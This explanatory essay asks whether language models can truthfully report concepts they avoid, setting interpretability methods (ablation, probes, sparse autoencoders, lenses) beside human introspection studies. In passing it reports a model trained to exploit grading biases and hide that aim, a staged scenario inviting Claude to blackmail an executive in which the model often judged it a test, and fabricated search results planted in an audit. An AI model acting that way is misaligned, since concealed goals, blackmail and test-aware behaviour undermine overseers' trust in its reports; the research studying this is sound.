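# Can language models truthfully report which concepts they are avoiding?

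## What does it mean for a language model to avoid a concept and to report it?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, each time computing what is likely to come next. If a user asks a chat model why it chose a word or what it is leaving out, it will usually give a fluent answer, which researchers call a self-report. Researchers have recently begun to study whether self-reports correspond to anything in the computation behind them. They call this subject *introspection*, a word borrowed from psychology and the philosophy of mind. Some of their research concerns concepts that a model keeps out of its text.

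Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the simple example of a user asking a model to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model complies by never using the word, though it may mention cutting boards and chopping. Suppose the user then asks what the model is avoiding, and it answers "knives".

The answer is true, but what produced it is much less clear. The word "knives" appears a few lines earlier in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt could have given the same answer. To find out whether the model drew on anything else, we have to look inside it.

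### Inside the model

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position, it maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe the residual stream as a "shared memory". At the bottom of the stack, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the top, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not from later ones.

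Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space of numbers. The Anthropic researchers find the direction for bread by recording the activations just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for a hundred other concepts. The result is called a *concept vector*. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses a similar method for "all caps", subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters.

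Experimenters can use a concept vector v to change an activation h. *Steering* adds the vector, h ← h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. *Ablation* removes the part of h that lies along v. If v has length one, this is h ← h − (h·v)v. Lindsey's *concept injection* is steering followed by a question about whether the model notices anything. The *Jacobian lens* reads activations without requiring experimenters to choose a concept beforehand. It lists the words that an activation makes the model disposed to say, now or later.

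All of these are approximations. A concept vector is one direction associated with bread, and other directions may also carry information about bread.

### Four ways for a concept to stay out of the text

The kitchen example is a case of *instructed suppression*, where the prompt forbids the concept. The model still seems to represent the forbidden concept, so there is something for it to report. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and could detect a forbidden concept more readily than one the prompt had never raised. This held even when the instruction described the concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Lindsey found something similar in Claude models that were told to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's vector was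 weaker than when the models were told to think about it, but still above baseline.

Those are correlations, as Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge. An ablation experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to showing that the model uses the concept to avoid it. Each prompt hinted at something without naming it. For France, the prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or one that the sentence was *not* describing. Ablating the hinted concept's vector in fairly early layers barely affected the naming task, but in the avoidance task the model's probability of wrongly producing that concept rose about fivefold. Ablating the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

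A model may also represent something and leave it unsaid without being told to avoid it. This is *withheld content*. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored them, but at a position inside those results the Jacobian lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between options such as animal welfare and cheap food, and the researchers then wrote the start of its answer to commit it to the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, while the lens showed a capitalised "BUT" right after the forced choice. The word ranked high on the lens's list and was far weaker when the forced choice matched the model's preference, but this doesn't establish that it was an unspoken objection.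 Whether or not it was, the model has something internal to report, and no instruction in the prompt reveals what it is.

*Down-weighted content* is a candidate that rises in earlier layers and that later layers suppress before it reaches the output. Ramnauth and Scassellati saw a similar pattern at the last token, where the forbidden concept was easiest to detect in roughly the first four of 32 layers and then faded. When they averaged over all tokens, the concept stayed detectable through nearly the whole stack, so the fading may be specific to the last token. Attention lets a later token read from an earlier one only at the same layer. If a trace exists at layer 3 and has vanished by layer 10, the model can report it only if some component in between picks it up. The Jacobian lens is little help here because its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

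A concept may also be missing because *experimenters removed it*. In that case the model is not avoiding anything by itself. After a complete removal it would have nothing to report about the concept, though it might detect that something had disturbed its activations. Removal can change what a model says. In a staged scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive, the Anthropic researchers ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

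But a "removed" concept may still be in use elsewhere in the model. In another experiment, the same researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The swap had kept the information that the passage was in Spanish from reaching the model's answers about the language, while other parts of the computation still used it.

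### Four properties of a report

The report "I am avoiding knives" is *accurate* if it matches the facts. It is *grounded* if the state it describes caused it and a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's example of accuracy without grounding is a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model, but only because it learned the sentence in training, not because it inspected itself. The kitchen answer may also be accurate without any such inspection, because the model can still read the ban.

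One could test this by ablating the knife vector, leaving the prompt unchanged, and asking again. If the model still answers "knives", the answer did not depend on that vector. If it doesn't, the ablation may have removed the model's information about what it was avoiding, or only its ability to produce the word. In the France experiment, ablation in late layers made the model less likely to produce "France" regardless of the task, presumably because those layers prepare the word for output.

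A report can be grounded even if any outsider could have made it. Suppose the model rereads its own description, finds chopping and cutting boards but no tool to chop with, and concludes that knives are missing. The report is grounded because the suppressed concept shaped the text and the text shaped the answer. But anyone else could draw the same conclusion from the text, so the report lacks *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. A hungry person just knows it, while others must rely on facial expressions, words or physiological measurements. For language models, the paper sets two conditions for privileged access to a quantity. An observer who has only the input and output text cannot reliably recover it, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

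*Sincerity* has no obvious meaning for a program. A workable definition is that a report is sincere if the model holds no information it could report that contradicts it. A sincere report can still be entirely made up. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. Nothing suggests that Gemini was hiding the real process, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the story to mimicry of how human writers talk. Psychologists call this kind of invention confabulation, and people do it too.

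The distinction matters most for false denials. Suppose a model answers "I am not avoiding anything" while a suppressed concept is active. The same words could have either of two causes. One is blindness, where the concept affects the output but never reaches the machinery that produces reports, much as the model above called a passage French while continuing it in Spanish. The other is concealment, where the model could report the concept but denies it. The Anthropic researchers examined a model that an earlier team had trained to exploit biases in the software that grades its answers, and to hide this aim from users. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its responses, even for neutral requests such as "What is 17 times 23?" If that model denied having a hidden aim, it would apparently have the information needed to answer truthfully.

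### Why avoided concepts are hard to ask about

A model that names a concept it is avoiding has stopped avoiding it. Most self-reports don't change what they describe in this way; reporting confidence, for example, does not make a model less confident. If a model has been told not to mention knives, a truthful answer breaks that instruction, so an evasive reply may show only that the model is obeying, not whether it can detect its own avoidance. Experimenters can lift the ban before they ask, but that changes the situation they wanted to study. They can also ask for an answer that does not contain the word, such as a yes or no.

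Evidence that a concept was active while the model was avoiding it has to come from positions before the model's answer. In the last few layers, activations mostly represent the next word the model will output, so a probe that detects "knife" there just as the model is answering "knives" has detected the upcoming answer.

A second difficulty is that asking the question can create the state it asks about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the lens to check for a target concept while models copied out an unrelated sentence. The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, but it appeared on most trials when the prompt mentioned it without any instruction. "Do not think about X" produced about the same rate as a bare mention, whereas telling the model that X was irrelevant to the task lowered the rate considerably. So "Are you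 avoiding knives?" may well activate the concept of knives in a model where it was inactive a moment earlier, and a "yes" could then be a correct report of a state that the question caused.

Leaving the concept out of the question does not fully solve this. The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 one of two questions, followed by a past-tense passage. If they asked what word comes next, the model's answer fit the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. If they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. An open question like "What are you leaving out?" might make a concept reportable in the same way.

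If the question comes after the kitchen description, it cannot change the activations the model has already computed for that description, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Experimenters can check those activations. The question can still affect the model's answer, so a control question helps. If the model reports avoiding spoons as readily as it reports avoiding knives, it is probably responding to the question rather than reporting what it avoided.

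### What should count as introspection?

Philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on what introspection is in people, and Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that it is hard to define precisely. The definitions proposed for language models differ mainly in the ways they allow a model's internal state to lead to its report about that state.

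Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection is the most permissive. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. The elephant story fails this test. Their example of a report that passes concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini cannot observe this setting directly, but a low temperature produces plain, predictable text, and the model correctly inferred from such text that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because, on some accounts, people also know their own minds by interpreting their own behaviour.

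Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He correctly says that he has a fever. His fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. For a report to count as introspection, they require the process behind it to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also reran the test in which models judge their own sampling temperature, using four models from OpenAI and Google. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be high, and when asked for a "factual" one, they judged it to be low, largely regardless of the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models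 were at judging it from the text.

Two further proposals make privileged access central. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues look for self-knowledge that a model's training data neither contains nor implies. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) asks that a model explain itself better than a second model could with the same resources. Unlike the others, Li also asks that causation run both ways, so that if training changes what a model says about its behaviour, the behaviour changes to match. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models meet the privileged-access standard "mixed". Binder and colleagues' fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their verdicts tracked their own internal probabilities no better than other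 models' probabilities.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's report of its own state. The report must be accurate and grounded, and the state's influence on it must be internal, which rules out a model working things out from text it has already written. The fourth criterion is a *metacognitive representation*, which means the model must represent something like "a thought about love" before or while it reports. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The statement would be accurate, but the model would have registered nothing about its own state before the last word. Lindsey admits that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. They ask whether the model notices an unexpected thought, and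 a tendency to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such a "yes" is enough. They apply the requirement of privileged access strictly, because a label that experimenters compute from a model's activations may still be guessable from the prompt. They also require *second-order computation*, which they explain by comparison with software. Any program uses the values in its memory, but a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A crude rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector exceeds a certain size could detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal path, without representing anything about its own state. This condition is nearly the same as Lindsey's fourth criterion, but Singh and colleagues disagree with Lindsey about what evidence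 would show that it is met. They want experiments in which self-monitoring and a crude trigger would give different answers and, eventually, an examination of the mechanism.

In the kitchen example, a model that merely reads the ban in the prompt fails every definition that requires privileged access. If it instead infers the concept from the chopping and cutting boards it wrote about, Comșa and Shanahan could accept the answer, while Song and colleagues, Lindsey, and Singh and colleagues would not. The hard case is a model with a built-in trigger that reliably outputs the name of whatever concept it is suppressing. Singh and colleagues would refuse to call that introspection, and they may be right that the word doesn't apply, but the trigger would still tell a user what the model is leaving out. Truthful reports of avoided concepts require grounding. To be more useful than a careful reading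 of the transcript, they must also be more accurate than the guesses of an outsider who has only the text. Second-order computation matters for the larger claim that the model monitors itself.

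## When do people observe their own thoughts, and when do they infer them?

The idea of checking a self-report against an outsider's guess comes from a dispute in psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explaining their own actions usually infer a plausible cause, as a stranger might, rather than observing the actual one, even though the inference feels like an observation.

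Nisbett and Wilson doubted only that people can observe the process by which one thing led to another. They granted that people know their sensations, their plans and what they are paying attention to, usually better than an observer does. A person might simply know the answer to "What are you avoiding?", but to answer "Why did you leave that out?" she has to identify a cause.

### Explaining a planted cause

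Nisbett and Wilson influenced people's behaviour in known ways so that they could tell when people explained it wrongly. In one study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

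When the experimenters asked directly whether the word pairs had influenced their answers, about a third of the students said yes. But these reports matched the pairs' actual influence poorly. For some of the intended words, no students reported an effect, and for another, the number who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

In a second study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its effect when the interviewer asked about it.

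Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier had used in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. Most people didn't think of this until Maier casually set a cord in motion, and then they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had given them the idea. Some people had earlier watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and all of them said that the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

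These studies have weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson list several of them. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. A planted cause also isn't necessarily the only cause. A tenth of the students said "Tide" without any cue, so a student who credited his mother's detergent may have named one real cause and missed another.

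### What an outsider would have guessed

If people can observe the causes of their judgments, they should explain those judgments better than strangers do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had swayed each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such facts would generally affect their own judgments.

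The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence. The observers were also accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost useless, and the observers did equally poorly.

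Nisbett and Wilson concluded that showing awareness requires a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who know only the general situation. The *text-only baseline* sets the same standard for language models by measuring how well a reader who sees only the text can guess the model's state. Nisbett and Wilson also proposed "causal theory controls" for studies of experts. If a stockbroker says she weighs earnings heavily, researchers should first find out how heavily she thinks an average stockbroker weighs them. Only what her report adds to that answer could count as awareness.

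The crisis-centre result is weaker than those correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, and averaging across readers hides anything an individual reader knew about herself. Critics who reanalysed the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to the logic, calling agreement between subjects and observers a confounded test. Two people can agree on something that one observed and the other guessed.

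The readers and observers made the same mistakes about liking, and shared mistakes are harder to explain away. Still, the comparison gives stronger evidence when a report is more accurate than the observers' guesses, because the report must then draw on some information the observers lack. If the report is only as accurate as their guesses, it could have come from that information or from what the observers also know.

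### Explaining a choice that nobody made

The planted causes changed how groups answered. More students said "Tide", but the experimenters could not show that any particular student's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

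The participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% even counting those who mentioned the swap only in a later interview. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews confirmed that people really had missed the swaps and weren't just afraid to mention something odd. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*.

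Some explanations could not have been memories of the choice, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the woman's dark hair. Others did reflect the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had picked her because she smiled. Many would have fitted either face. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored those explanations no differently from the rest for emotion, detail or certainty. Johansson and colleagues note that this could cast doubt on explanations given without a swap too, since people may also be making those up. It is equally possible that people have real preferences, for smiles or dark hair, and can find something to like in most faces. Either way, the detail and confidence of an explanation don't show that it gives the real reason for the choice.

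Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, propose using the card trick to revive a line of research that psychologists often cited but no longer pursued. But failing to notice a swapped photograph is partly a failure to remember a face, so it doesn't prove that the person was unaware of her reasons while she was choosing.

In split-brain patients, the real cause of an action cannot reach speech by the usual route. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere only and a snow scene to his right hemisphere only. He then pointed to related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.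 His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had received no information about the snow. When the researchers asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes up reasons for whatever the person has done. The patient never said that he didn't know, so the case shows that a person can be unaware of what caused his own action without realizing it. A handful of patients with unusual brains cannot show how often healthy people make up reasons in this way.

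### Reporting a thought while trying to suppress it

None of these people were trying to keep something out of mind. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came to mind. For five minutes, half of them tried not to think of a white bear and rang a bell whenever they mentioned or thought of it. For the next five minutes, they tried to think of it and used the bell in the same way. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

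The students who began by suppressing the thought had it about six times in five minutes, counting both bell rings and spoken mentions. Three quarters of these were bell rings with no mention, so a transcript of their speech would not have shown them. If the students rang honestly, the bell gave information that was missing from the transcript. We would want the same from a model's report about an avoided concept.

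Nobody can check a ring against the thought itself when the student said nothing about the bear, but the spoken mentions allow a partial check, since each should have come with a ring. When students were trying to think of the bear, they failed to ring for about two in five mentions, perhaps because a long story about bears felt like a single thought. They missed only about one in seven while suppressing it, and may have been more alert to the thought because they were trying to avoid it. Willingness to report lapses also mattered. In a follow-up, students who had not practised thinking aloud reported fewer lapses, and Wegner and colleagues suggest that people must be comfortable with such reports before they will admit to difficulty.

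Wegner later developed a theory of *ironic processes*, summarised in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009). According to the theory, suppressing a thought involves two processes. One is a deliberate search for distractors, such as objects in the room, to think about instead of the bear. The other is an unconscious monitor that checks for the forbidden thought so that the person can push it away again. The search takes effort but the monitor takes very little, so when stress or a second task leaves too little effort for the search, the monitor keeps running and makes the thought more likely to surface.

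If Wegner is right, a person who is avoiding a thought has a mental process that monitors for it. She may not be able to report what this monitor detects, and most of the evidence that it exists comes from indirect measures. People name the colour of a printed word more slowly if they have been trying to suppress that word. Under time pressure, they blurt out a forbidden word more often than people who are trying to concentrate on it. By contrast, Wegner found that ironic effects, in which trying to suppress a thought brings it to mind, appear only sporadically during suppression when people report their thoughts.

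People trying to keep a secret can also reveal it in their speech. In one experiment, speakers described a triangle to a partner who could not see a second, larger triangle. When the experimenters told them to conceal the larger triangle, they became more likely to say "small triangle", so the partner could infer that there was a larger one.

However, suppression often succeeds. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. The suppressors had the thought less often, by 1.38 standard deviations, when they had no other task, but more often, by 0.34, when they had a second task. Wegner and colleagues had also reported a *rebound*, in which students who first suppressed thoughts of a white bear later thought about it more than students who started by thinking about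 it. Across the pooled studies, the rebound was only 0.19 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for bias from small studies.

The result for people doing a second task fits Wegner's theory, but the studies that showed it also tended to use indirect measures. The second task may have brought the thought back, or the measures may have picked up something that people don't report. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* suggests a third possibility, that switching between tasks disrupts suppression.

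It is also unclear what the indirect measures capture. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, notes that these measures do not consistently correlate with the number of thoughts people report. People may also disagree about what to count, such as whether remembering the instruction not to think of a white bear is a thought about a white bear. An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found that the size of the rebound depended partly on how researchers measured the thoughts.

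Other experiments suggest that suppressing a thought can leave people with less to report. In *think/no-think* studies, which Niczyporuk reviews, people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. They later remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they learned but did not see again. So a person who says "I don't know" when later asked about a suppressed thought may be answering accurately.

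### Lapses that people miss

The bell records only the thoughts that people notice. In studies of mind-wandering, the psychologist Jonathan Schooler and colleagues devised a way to look for unnoticed thoughts as well. Participants read a text and pressed a key whenever they noticed their attention drifting. The experimenters also interrupted them at random moments to ask whether their attention had drifted. Often it had, and the participants hadn't noticed, even though they had been watching for it.

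In 2009, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler gave 54 men either alcohol or a placebo before a reading task. The men who drank alcohol were more likely to say their minds had wandered when someone interrupted them to ask. After accounting for this increase, they were also less likely to notice the wandering on their own. Alcohol therefore changed both how often lapses happened and how often the men noticed them, which together determine how many lapses people report unprompted.

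Baird, Schooler and colleagues applied the method to suppression in 2013. Their participants tried not to think about a former romantic partner. Participants caught some of these thoughts themselves, but when asked at random moments, they often reported having one they had not caught. These uncaught thoughts were more common when participants had an additional task, as ironic process theory would predict.

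Asking people a question at random times still relies on self-report, and a question about a former partner can bring that partner to mind. However, the thoughts caught this way coincided with weaker attention to the surroundings, which is some evidence that they had begun before the question. If so, people had not noticed a thought that they could report when asked, so their failure to volunteer it did not mean they were unable to report it.

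### Reports that hold up

Nisbett and Wilson's critics looked for conditions under which people's reports are reliable. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to at the moment. They recommended having people think aloud while solving a problem, without asking them to explain anything, because asking for reasons makes people add inferences and can change how they do the task. People who report later must rely on memory and may fill its gaps with guesses. On this view, "It just dawned on me" was a poor answer to Maier's question partly because he asked people how they got the idea only after they had it.

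Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall the act of choosing in detail. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware through specific mental acts. The interview may instead have improved participants' memory of the face they had picked, which would let them notice the swap whether or not they knew their reasons.

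The best evidence for privileged access comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a second. For choices between films it was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

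Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This was a harder test than the one at the crisis centre, where observers had only a general description.

Participants' advantage over observers may not come entirely from observing their own decisions. A woman who knows she hates traffic can report that it weighed heavily in her decision without having noticed herself weigh anything. Morris and colleagues tested one version of this idea and found that observers of a similar age and background to the participant did no better than other observers. But observers with a similar background still don't know the participant's personal history.

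The participants also had favourable conditions for reporting accurately. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes that mattered were on the screen. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) without these participants. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about the order of the stockings. So the two sets of results are compatible, and they suggest which conditions lead people to infer their thoughts rather than observe them.

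### Checks for a language model

Asking why encourages a respondent to theorize about the cause. After a model describes a kitchen, experimenters could ask which object it avoided mentioning and, separately, why. They can check the first answer against the model's activations, but to check the second they have to change the supposed cause and run the model again. People probably find the first kind of question easier because it concerns what they are attending to. It may not be easier for a model, since a concept can affect what the model writes without the model being able to report it.

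People are most convincing, and easiest to mislead, when a plausible answer is available. Suppose experimenters train a model to leave candles out of kitchen descriptions without ever stating the rule, and most readers of those descriptions would guess that knives are missing. If the model says it is avoiding knives, it is guessing. Experimenters could also adapt Maier's useless hint by adding a conspicuous remark about spoons to the prompt. They would confirm that removing the remark leaves the description unchanged, then see whether the model says the remark influenced the text.

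Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook *nonevents*, things whose absence affected a judgment, and to cite things that had happened instead. Language models may be especially prone to this error because they imitate how people explain themselves. A model that has learned this pattern would explain its text by citing what the text contains, which would not include a concept it had avoided.

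The students remembered the word pairs but didn't recognise their effect. The equivalent for a model is a phrase in the prompt that changes the output without being an obvious reason for it. Steering is a harder test because it adds no words that the model could read, so a model that fails to report the effect of steering isn't failing in the same way the students did.

Experimenters could ask about a concept immediately after the description and again after several thousand words of unrelated text. If the later answers are no better than an outsider's guesses but sound as confident as before, the model is probably inferring them. This test is only loosely comparable to one of human memory, which fades, because a model can still attend to what it computed at earlier positions as long as the conversation fits within its context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

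A model could flag a forbidden concept whenever it "comes to mind", as the students did with the bell, but the flag would become part of the text and could keep the concept active. Random questioning is easier with models than with people because experimenters can copy a conversation at any point and question the copy without disturbing the original. They would still need control questions about concepts that were not active.

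Extra mental load has no clear equivalent in language models. Experimenters can give a model a second task, but nobody has established that avoidance takes effort for a model. A forbidden word that stays active in a model also doesn't imply a monitor like Wegner's, because the word could stay active simply because the model can attend to the ban at every step.

The observer comparison is the human test that applies best to language models, provided that the observer is an outsider. *Worth the Weight* gave language models and people choices between homes and asked both for their decision weights. ChatGPT4o reported its weights less accurately than people did, while ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. Accurate reports don't show that the models observed their weights, because a model could also infer them from its earlier choices or from what people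 generally want in a home.

A second copy of the same model would be a poor observer. If it receives the whole conversation, it computes essentially the same activations at every position as the first copy, because these depend only on the model's weights and the text. It would then have whatever access the first copy had, whereas a person who reads a transcript of someone's speech does not acquire the speaker's brain state. The observer should be a person or a different model. A copy can serve only if experimenters have altered the first model's activations in a way that the text does not show.

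## How can a model's report be checked against its activations?

Experimenters can record every activation in a language model, but the recording is a long list of numbers. To check the model's report, they need a way to tell from those numbers whether a concept, such as knives, was active. An error at that step can make a truthful report look false or a lucky guess look like self-knowledge.

### Training a probe

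The most common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes an activation vector h and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To build a knife probe, experimenters might collect a thousand passages and label each one by whether it concerns knives. They run the passages through the model and record h at one layer and one token position. Training then adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until f(h) is close to 1 for the knife passages and close to 0 for the others. The experimenters test the probe on passages left out of training, and count the concept as active when the output exceeds a threshold such as 0.5.

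Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies of whether models represent linguistic properties, and reviews its shortcomings. The main one is that a probe can detect information that the model never uses. A model might compute that knives are relevant to a recipe and then do nothing with the result. If it later denied thinking about knives, the probe would make the denial look false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe steering as a causal test, in which experimenters push the activations along w and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If it does, the model probably uses that direction, although the push may also have changed something else.

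A probe can also detect a word instead of a concept. If "knife" appears in every positive training passage and in no negative one, the probe may learn to detect only the word, and it will then give a high score to any prompt with an instruction not to mention knives. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by measuring only what activations add to a baseline that is given the identity of each word. They found that parts of speech are accessible in deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

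A more powerful classifier would not necessarily be a better probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that even a neural network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is large enough. Such a probe might itself infer from traces of the text that knives are relevant. A linear probe can compute little on its own, so its success suggests that the concept is in a form that later layers could easily use.

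A linear probe is simple, but it can miss a concept that the model doesn't represent as a single direction in activation space. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces instead. A probe trained on ordinary passages about knives may also fail on a model that is avoiding knives, if avoidance changes how the model represents the concept. If the probe misses the concept, the check would wrongly count the model's truthful "yes" as a false alarm.

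### Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

A probe detects only the concept that experimenters trained it to detect. A *sparse autoencoder* can reveal concepts they hadn't thought of. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The vector z holds the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strong and give it a label, such as "knives".

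Training sparse autoencoders to use few features also causes errors. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In a related failure called *absorption*, the general feature remains but does not activate on some of the examples it should cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature already covers that word. A "knives" feature could likewise fail to activate on a passage about bread knives, and experimenters who checked only that feature would conclude that the concept was absent.

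A feature's label can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a coherent human interpretation may play no part in the model's later computation. Features may respond unreliably to text unlike the autoencoder's training data.

The *logit lens* requires no training. It applies the model's final step, which turns the residual stream into token scores, at an earlier layer. This shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. The method suits down-weighted content because experimenters can see a word rise in the list of candidates and then fall before the output.

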